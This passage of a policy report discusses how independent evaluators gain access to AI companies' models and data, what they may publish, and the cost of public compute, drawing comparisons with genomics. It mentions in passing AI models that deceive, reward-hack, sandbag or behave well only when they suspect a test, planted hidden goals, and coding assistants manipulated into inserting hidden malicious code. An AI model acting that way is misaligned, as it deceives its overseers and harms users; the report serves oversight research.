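EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that access comparable to an employee's lets evaluators watch models develop in training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators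 should be able to see.

OpenAI ties access more closely to a particular question. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope of each project and for working in a secure environment on its premises. According to the scopes Mowshowitz quotes, METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can sample checkpoints from that run, read its records and set its own priorities within that scope. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work seems to be the kind of white-box work that Charnock and colleagues had not found in January. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

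Critics object that these scopes are too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that access to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what the evaluations are missing. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

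The two companies differ in much the same way as dbGaP, which approves projects, and All of Us, which approves people. But dbGaP's committees enforce donors' consent, whereas OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, and limiting each team to what its project needs is a standard way to protect them. This limit also makes evaluators less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

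### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce will therefore mostly be checking whether OpenAI's own tests work.

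From early December, the team will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw reasoning and run some of its own tools and tests on them. It can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

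These terms span more than one access level. Queries and raw reasoning belong to AL1, and the announcement does not mention fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations. The transcripts and safety documents are closer to AL3. Six weeks is about 30 business days, which is also in the AL3 range, though the Christmas holidays fall in the middle. This mixture is sensible because someone checking whether OpenAI's deception test works learns more from thousands of old transcripts than from the model's activations. But the sandbagging experiments suggest that if a model has learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test, Transluce may have trouble detecting this without fine-tuning the model or examining its internals.

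Suppose the transcripts show a model writing in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. The team might want to test earlier checkpoints to find out when in training this began. If it doesn't have those checkpoints, it must ask OpenAI, which decides whether to provide them. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can take the matter to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

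The right to report refusals gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, but a six-week project leaves little time for an appeal. If a request took two weeks to reach the committee and a third to settle, half the pilot would be over. GovAI proposes the opposite default, in which evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Delay would then be less of a problem for the evaluator, because the company would have to justify a refusal first.

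Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

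## Who controls what may be published

An evaluator who has tested a model may still need the company's agreement before publishing the evidence. Genome researchers have also had to accept limits on publication, mostly to protect the scientists who produced the data or the people whose DNA was studied. An AI company's limits protect its own secrets, and that company is usually the subject of the evaluator's report.

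### Who gets to write the first paper

The Bermuda Principles had not settled the problem of credit. Using a laboratory's nightly data to study a single gene did the laboratory no harm, but a rival with good software could download a nearly finished genome, count its genes, compare it with other species and publish the main results while the laboratory was still closing gaps. Some sequencing centres used notices on their websites to ask outsiders not to publish on a whole genome or chromosome before the centre did. GenBank imposed no such condition, so a scientist who downloaded the same sequence there might never see the notice.

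In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust invited about 40 people, including data producers, data users, database managers and journal editors, to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to find a fairer arrangement for sharing genomic data. They agreed that funders should require early release and that producers should announce each project in a short paper that others could cite. In return, users should cite that paper and respect the producers' interest in publishing the first large-scale analysis. The participants chose not to make this a condition of using the data. They relied instead on users' courtesy and on editors and reviewers to notice breaches.

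This courtesy had no end date, so a slow laboratory could expect others to wait for years. It was also unclear whether a study of, say, 200 genes counted as a large-scale analysis. More than 100 people met in Toronto in May 2009 to refine the idea and extend it to other kinds of data. They wanted producers to state at the start which analyses they planned and when they expected to publish them. Users could publish anything else, and should contact the producers if their plans overlapped. The Toronto recommendations made the request clearer, but still depended on goodwill.

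NIH tried a firmer rule for dbGaP. From January 2008, scientists who deposited a genome-wide association study could have a publication embargo of up to 12 months from the date the data became available. Approved users could analyse the data during that time but could not submit a paper or present their results in public. Users had accepted the embargo in their data use agreements, so NIH could penalise anyone who broke it.

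NIH dropped the embargo in a new policy that took effect in January 2015. Producers of human data could instead ask NIH to hold the data back for up to six months, after which users could publish at any time. This rule was easier to enforce because users could not publish on data they didn't have, but it also kept outsiders from starting work until the data were released.

### Disputes over early publication

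The best-known breach of the dbGaP embargo was almost trivial. In September 2009, a group at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, days after it appeared online. The group had used dbGaP data that was under embargo for another few weeks. The retraction was embarrassing, but NIH did not object to the findings, and the embargo would have allowed the group to publish the same analysis a month later.

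Disputes were harder to settle without a fixed date. The microbiologist Rudolf Amann and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that anyone should be free to publish on data in a public database. They thought the requests from Fort Lauderdale and Toronto had left users unsure what they were allowed to do. Data producers could reply that without some protection they would deposit their data later. Both sides were probably right, which is a good argument for a short embargo with a fixed end.

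The GISAID dispute of 2023 was more serious because the data bore on the origin of a pandemic. GISAID suspended Florence Débarre's group for reporting the raccoon dog DNA before the Chinese team, whose paper came out in *Nature* that April. Débarre's group published a full analysis in *Cell* in September 2024. The finding was not suppressed, but if the group had tried to download the data a few days later, after they had disappeared from view, a rule about credit might have kept an important result from the public.

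### What output checkers look for

Output checking in secure research environments protects the people whose data is studied. Reviewers look for small counts, extreme values (such as the age of the oldest patient), graphs in which each dot is one person, and files that accidentally include individual records.

Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal information about a person when combined. Suppose a researcher exports a table showing that 47 people in a county carry a certain variant. A week later she exports a second table that leaves out one village and shows 46. Anyone with both tables can work out that one person in the village carries the variant, and the neighbours may be able to guess who. A reviewer therefore has to compare each request with earlier exports, including those by other researchers. This is one reason review commonly takes a few days, and it can take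 longer for a large or unusual file.

A reviewer who finds a problem usually asks the researcher to merge small groups, round the numbers or drop a column. All of Us leaves more of this checking to its users. They must make sure that they don't publish any figure describing between one and 20 participants unless the programme grants an exception.

These rules can keep a true and useful result out of print. A geneticist studying a disease that affects 12 people in the data may be unable to report her main result. She could publish the same result if it came from 12,000 people, because the reviewer doesn't judge whether it is correct, interesting or embarrassing to the archive.

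### Exceptions in genomics

Most limits on publishing genomic research concerned timing or privacy, and did not let a data holder block a finding because it was unwelcome. There are exceptions, some well justified.

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010, paying 41 members $700,000 and returning the remaining samples. Some tribes now insist on approving papers in advance. The Navajo Nation's research board, for example, reviews manuscripts about its people before researchers submit them to a journal, and can refuse any that it expects to harm the community. This is real power over content, but it is held by the subjects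 of the research, who know from experience that research can harm them without it.

Commercial sponsors wanted time to examine data before it was published. In the early 1990s, Human Genome Sciences funded a research institute run by Craig Venter, and in return it could examine the institute's sequences for at least six months before Venter published them, which was long enough to apply for patents. The delay was unpopular but temporary.

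A data holder can also prevent an unwelcome finding by rejecting the project at the start. In 2022, James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, complained that NIH was refusing access to dbGaP data for research on the genetics of intelligence and education. This is one side's account, and NIH's committees weigh the risk of stigma, which is a legitimate thing to prevent. Still, a committee that rejects a project because of its possible findings has less need to control publication. Similarly, an AI company that bars an evaluator from examining a question will have no findings from that evaluator on it to redact.

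### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

METR took this further in March 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed each of Anthropic's five redactions (METR, 2026). Four were labeled "intellectual property protection", although METR thought one of these was merely commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR suggested adding operational security to the stated reason. METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more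 about the risk. With this review, readers had to trust METR rather than Anthropic about what had been cut.

This kind of check covers only passages that were originally in the report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also provided a separate non-public document with an internal review, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey. A company can leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much the public is missing.

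Anthropic has let METR publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, the staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report.

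Anthropic had the right to veto publication of at least one review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. To its credit, the company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. However, this review was published, and outsiders might never have heard of one that Anthropic had vetoed. The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 for METR's embedded team are better because they give the company no veto and allow it only narrow redactions.

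### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work had started in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

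Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. Readers can inspect part of the basis for the estimate, an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team settled on about 2 partly because of evidence that nobody else can see.

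Anthropic gave METR internal measures of training, figures on computing power, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop research from accelerating further. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusion that it found no bottleneck strong enough to do so, which is perhaps the most worrying conclusion in the assessment.

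Anthropic left in several passages that a company determined to suppress bad news would have removed. In its public report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2. METR revealed that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR also calculated from Anthropic's own data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

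### Anthropic's reason and the critics' answer

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

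This reason is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would be dangerous too, whoever profits from secrecy. The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. The evidence for METR's question was bound to be sensitive. A study of whether a model deceives its users could probably publish far more of its data without helping a rival train a better model.

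Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made the case for publishing evidence six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment required them to do so. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so other scientists might well have read it differently. METR regretted that readers had to rely so heavily on its judgement.

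Cotra gives two further reasons. Competitors find it hard to share safety methods privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's work mainly from what they publish. And if evaluators have to show their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. She concedes that some redactions are unavoidable, but cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI as an example of how much an evaluator can still convey. The report left out some technical material, but she thinks it gave readers enough to interpret the events about as well as she could.

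Other critics want somebody in authority to see the full text, even if the public can't. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, giving the same reason as before. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this reason justified not publishing the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. He seems right on this narrow point, provided that the committee can keep the text secret, because a few members of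 parliament reading it in confidence would not speed up another developer.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

OpenAI's pilots have more detailed rules, some of them stricter. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see the text before release and can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions. It also plans to describe its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

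Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This restriction could matter more than the redactions. Anthropic let METR include scores for unreleased models in the November assessment, and Mowshowitz points out that those scores changed how the results could be interpreted. With public models alone, a reader could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Scores for the newer internal models made that much harder to believe and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An evaluator working under Transluce's terms could have reported only the public-model results, which were less alarming. Outsiders also have no other way to study internal models.

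Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can ask for the redaction of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI could usually give confidentiality as its reason. Apollo Research can explain publicly what limited its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

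Apollo's team also can't publish something important that an OpenAI employee tells them in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The rule prevents a stray remark from becoming a published fact. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in full. They might frustrate an investigator, because what only an employee would tell her is often the hardest to prove from documents.

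OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before they are made public. Security researchers already allow time for fixes, and the safe harbour proposal for AI testing allows a delay of up to 90 days. A delay with a fixed end date resembles the embargoes in genomics. Without an end date, a company could keep a finding quiet until it had replaced the model.

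### Time limits, disclosure, a third reader and appeal

The table compares two limits from genomics with two from AI.

| Limit | What the holder can keep back | When the limit ends | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH embargo, 2008 to 2015 | Any publication on the data | After 12 months at most | The date on which it ends |
| Output checking | Details that could identify someone | Never | Little, beyond merged or missing figures |
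| Anthropic's redactions, November 2026 | Any non-public information | No date given | That redactions occurred and whether conclusions depend on them |
| OpenAI's terms for Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | No date given | Whether the limits meaningfully affected the conclusions |

A time limit on secrecy would probably harm AI companies less than they fear. Details of how a company trained a model lose much of their commercial value once rivals catch up, which can take less than a year. Once the limit expired, scientists could check METR's reasoning about a model, too late to affect decisions about that model but in time to decide how far to trust METR's next assessment. Some details, such as a way around a security system, might need to stay secret for longer.

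Disclosing redactions is already common, and it helps somewhat. If METR had been unable to mention the missing evidence, readers would have judged its conclusions by the benchmark index alone and might have dismissed them as weak. But readers who know that evidence is missing still can't evaluate that evidence.

Transluce will give its complete findings, including those on internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare them with the published version and ask OpenAI's management about any difference. It is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is not a neutral outsider because it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. A parliamentary committee would be more independent, though it would know less about AI and might be more likely to leak the findings.

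Transluce can appeal redactions to the same board committee that hears disputes over access. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories asked for full editorial control, which would make such appeals unnecessary, but no company is likely to let outsiders decide alone which of its secrets to publish. A more modest change would be to let an outside body review both versions and rule on disputed redactions. METR did much of this work in March 2026 when it assessed Anthropic's five redactions, but it could only give an opinion.

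## Public archives and public compute

The Bermuda Principles let anyone use the human genome sequence, but a small laboratory also needed an archive to keep the sequence available and software to find a gene among its 3 billion letters. Governments paid for both, and researchers used them free of charge. Outside testers of AI models similarly need computing power. Governments have begun to supply it, though so far mostly for other kinds of research.

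### Three archives with the same contents

GenBank and what is now the European Nucleotide Archive date from the early 1980s. They exchange data daily with the DNA Data Bank of Japan, as Maxson Jones and colleagues describe, so the three archives hold nearly the same collection.

NIH pays for GenBank, the member states of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory pay for most of the European archive, and the Japanese government pays for the Japanese archive. Each archive holds a full copy of the data, so no single funder or director can cut researchers off from it, whereas GISAID could do so by suspending their accounts.

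Archives are free to use but expensive to run. In *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals*, Speir, Teh and colleagues (2025) estimate that NIH sets aside about 10 per cent of the budget of most large genomics projects for collecting and distributing the data. For instance, The Cancer Genome Atlas spent about $3 million of $33 million this way. Part of the money pays for "data wranglers", who check submissions and make the labels consistent. Without them, laboratories described the same disease as "COVID-19", "COVID19" and "novel coronavirus pneumonia", which slowed anyone trying to collect all the samples.

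Speir and colleagues have built more than ten data portals, and in their experience a funder always has to step in at some point to make some laboratories submit their data. So an archive still depends on someone who can enforce a release rule.

### Free tools for reading the genome

In July 2000 David Haussler and his graduate student Jim Kent, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, put the assembled draft of the human genome online. Powell (2021), in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, describes their website as the first web-based tool for exploring the whole sequence. A user of this kind of genome browser can type in the name of a gene and see where it lies, which genes are next to it and what other researchers have recorded about that stretch of DNA. With NIH's free BLAST service, a user can paste in an unknown sequence, and NIH's computers search GenBank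 for similar ones.

Genome browsers and BLAST mattered because Celera was selling software and annotations along with its sequence. A laboratory with a free copy of the genome but no programmer would still have had a reason to subscribe. With these tools, a biologist who studied one gene could do much of the same work on an ordinary office computer.

### Cloud platforms and their charges

Free computing became harder to provide once archives held hundreds of thousands of whole genomes. A public server can look up one gene in a moment, but comparing half a million genomes can occupy many machines for days. Researchers therefore usually pay for their own processing and storage on the cloud platforms that now hold these collections.

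UK Biobank charges for access. Under the scale it introduced in 2021, a project paid £3,000 to £9,000 for three years, depending on the kinds of data it used, with a £500 rate for students and for researchers in poorer countries. Processing on its cloud platform cost extra. All of Us charges nothing for access. AnVIL, the NHGRI-funded cloud platform for genomic data, doesn't charge approved researchers to use its data, but they pay the cloud company for computing.

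If an analysis cost 10 cents of processing per genome, the $300 in starter credits from All of Us would cover 3,000 genomes. Analyzing all 535,000 genomes in All of Us would cost $53,500.

Researchers whose grants don't cover cloud bills are the most likely to be priced out. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Geneticists with large grants may be better off, but students and staff at small colleges probably are not. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes that Congress fund a shared platform for federal biological data, which could use the national laboratories' storage and computers. If the government also paid for the processing, the platform would restore some of the access that GenBank's users had.

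### Public compute programmes for AI

Public compute programmes lend researchers time on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. According to the same 2024 survey, a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time. The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Size | Public money | How researchers get time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | About 900 research teams and educators served in two and a half years | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Application for time on partners' systems |
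| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Cambridge, plus a newer Cambridge machine | More than £1 billion for expansion by 2030 | Several routes, from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours |
| California's CalCompute | No capacity yet | None until the legislature provides it | Proposed rules due by 1 January 2027 |
| EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body | Several large machines, including JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 | Calls for proposals, with separate routes for companies |

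NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads NAIRR and works with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors that supply computers, data and models. Bruch (2026) explains in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the $35 million will pay for coordination, training, user support and a single national website. That is $7 million a year and not mainly for buying chips, so NAIRR's capacity will still depend on what its partners contribute. In *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, describes a monthly cycle for allocating computing time.

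Britain is spending much more on its own machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out a plan to expand capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. First-time users can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four to five GPUs continuously. The typical academic in the survey already had about that many GPUs, though the British chips are probably faster than most of theirs.

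Larger projects compete for time. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI in Bristol, or about two months of the whole machine's time. Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Academic projects had to be led by someone at lecturer level or above. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was automatically rejected. Reviewers' scores placed proposals in three tiers, and a partial lottery chose among strong proposals when there wasn't enough computing time for all of them. The government can pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

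The lottery is a sensible way to choose among proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. But the criteria favoured people who had used GPUs before and could show they needed more, so a newcomer would have to start with the smaller grant.

A 2025 California statute created CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be housed preferably within the University of California, but it exists only in law. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the 14-member group that should design the cluster can't form until the legislature provides money. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the group's report and shows no report filed.

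The European Union and national computing centres share control of EuroHPC. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the clearest existing case of a shared computing resource governed at several levels. The arrangement spreads the cost, and a researcher in a small country can apply for time on a machine that her own government could not afford.

### How much goes to safety evaluation

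Safety evaluation seems to be a small part of these programmes. Britain's 2026 call listed six priorities: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A team that wanted to test models for dangerous abilities would have had to present its work as something else. A 2025 call included fundamental AI research and national security, where such a team might have fitted more easily.

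The British research funder STFC (2024) listed a share of the Isambard-AI supercomputer for the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, but did not say how large it was. Academics can't apply for that share through the open calls.

NAIRR's stated goals include AI security, trust and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Two of the five projects described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* are relevant to safety. One, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric. When the NAIRR pilot opened, OpenAI offered it up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. NSF's account gives no total for safety work, so it is hard to tell whether these examples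 are typical.

Companies' figures are not much better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety, based on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. The White House accord sets no minimum. A public programme could easily produce better figures by asking applicants whether their project tests the safety of AI models and publishing the total each year.

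### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers examine and alter the internals of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without having to run the models themselves. Northeastern University leads it with a $9 million NSF grant.

Running a large model is often harder than downloading its weights. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note that a model with 530 billion parameters, or weights, takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so a researcher has to split it across many chips and make her experiment work with every piece. The team looked at 184 papers on models' internals. Among those published since February 2023, 61 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. Much stronger open models were available by then,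 so the team thinks engineering and equipment were part of the problem.

In one example of how NDIF works, a researcher wants to know what three neurons (individual units in the network) do in a small version of Meta's Llama model. On her own computer, she writes a few lines of code that give the model the words "The truth is the", set the three neurons to a high value halfway through the calculation, and save the result. The program NNsight turns her code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF's servers run those operations during the model's calculation and return only the values she asked to save. With the three neurons set high, the model produces a word like "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

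Many people can use the same loaded copy of a model on NDIF at once, because each experiment may need it for less than a second. On an ordinary supercomputer, each person would have to reserve chips and load a separate copy. Researchers can also compute gradients and train small additions to the model, so NDIF offers much of what an evaluator would want from white-box access.

NDIF is small for a national service. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four older GPUs each, for a total of 32 GPUs. The largest models it lists are Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, both far behind today's frontier. It also reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, though NNsight can also run on researchers' own machines. The public servers are free to use, but users need a US affiliation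 or an American collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

### The price of a useful confidence interval

Researchers who test closed models need money for API fees more than they need GPUs. The fees can be large when the test involves an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, because at each step the model processes the record of its earlier steps again.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a one-line warning makes Claude Fable 5.2 less likely to break its user's rules. She has 500 software tasks in which breaking a rule is tempting. On each task the agent takes 50 steps, and its record grows to 80,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 20,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output and $0.20 per million for re-reading text held in a cache. Adding text to the cache costs 25 per cent more than ordinary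 input on Anthropic's price list for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the calculation assumes $10 per million here. One task then costs:

- $0.80 for the 20,000 tokens the model writes
- $0.80 for putting all 80,000 tokens in the cache
- $0.40 for re-reading an average of 40,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, or 2 million in total

That makes $2 a task, or $1,000 for one pass through the benchmark. The estimate is close to actual costs. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass of SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, cost $715 to $935 with three frontier models in June 2026.

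One pass is not enough, because an agent may break a rule on one attempt and obey it on the next. Suppose it breaks the rules one time in ten on half of the tasks and nine times in ten on the other half. The chance variation on each task is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she runs all n tasks K times with the warning and K times without it, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.09 ÷ (n × K))

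| Runs per task, with and without the warning | Total cost | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | ±3.7 percentage points |
| 3 | $6,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 10 | $20,000 | ±1.2 points |

Three runs would be a reasonable choice, since a warning that changed behaviour by less than 2 points would probably interest few people. They would cost six times the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI gives a safety researcher for a year. Those credits work only on OpenAI's models, which may be no cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, both a quarter more than Fable 5.2's.

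The margins apply only to these 500 tasks. To estimate how often the agent breaks rules on similar tasks in general, the evaluator also has to allow for the chance that she picked an easy or a hard set. In this example, the margin for that estimate is about ±4.4 points after one run and ±3.8 after three, and no number of repeats would bring it below ±3.5. Writing more tasks would help more than repeating the same ones. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents on biology data, accounts for the choice of tasks by averaging three runs of each task and calculating the interval from those averages. Counting every run as a separate task would make the result look more precise than it is.

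Longer tasks cost much more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $17.79 per task on a test of extended office work. At that price, $1,000 pays for 56 tasks, each run once.

Evaluators can save some money by stopping runs early or accepting slower processing. Shi and colleagues trained a program to stop an agent once its success or failure was clear, which cut the tokens used on SWE-bench Verified by about 30 per cent. But stopping early also changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average, a serious error when measuring a difference of 2 points. Anthropic has offered half-price processing for requests that can wait, though this suits single questions better than an agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step.

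Many benchmark authors seem to save money by running fewer tests. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks that reported results without confidence intervals, and attributes this to the expense. Srinivasan's *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven benchmarks on which more expensive agents appeared to perform better. In 27 of 35 such steps up in price, the data could not establish that the more expensive agent was better. A safety claim based on a similar gap between two models deserves the same doubt.

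Most public compute programmes offer GPU hours, which can't be used to pay for API access, and research grants often can't either. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) observes that funders rarely design grants to cover API services, although these serve the same purpose as computing time. Letting grants cover API fees would be one of the cheapest ways to help independent testers. A public fund of $1 million a year would pay for more than 160 comparisons like the one above, and no company would choose who got the money.

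### What public compute can do about closed models

Researchers cannot run Claude or GPT on a public supercomputer, however many GPU hours they have, because the companies keep the weights private. This is a serious objection to treating public compute as a substitute for access. If a government has to choose between buying more chips and securing outsiders' access to closed models, securing access would probably do more for the safety of the models most people use.

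Public compute is still useful for replication. Only four teams took part in the hidden-objectives experiment at Anthropic, too few to measure the value of deeper access. University groups could plant hidden goals in open-weight models and repeat the experiment with many more teams. The smallest British grant, 10,000 GPU hours, would probably be enough to fine-tune dozens of medium-sized models for this.

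Researchers can also use open-weight models to develop methods. An evaluator who gets one week with a closed model can start testing on the first day if she has already debugged her tools on a large open model through NDIF. Some methods will fail on the closed model because it is more capable or its developer trained it differently, but she will know that they worked on the open one.

The most ambitious use would be for a neutral party to host closed models. A company would place a copy of its weights with a public laboratory. Evaluators would send their experiments to the laboratory, much as they do with NDIF, and it would run them and return the results. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to study a trillion-parameter model without holding a copy. Public laboratories are also gaining experience of running models for others. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI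 inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) describes a service at Argonne National Laboratory that lets researchers across the United States use language models on its supercomputers.

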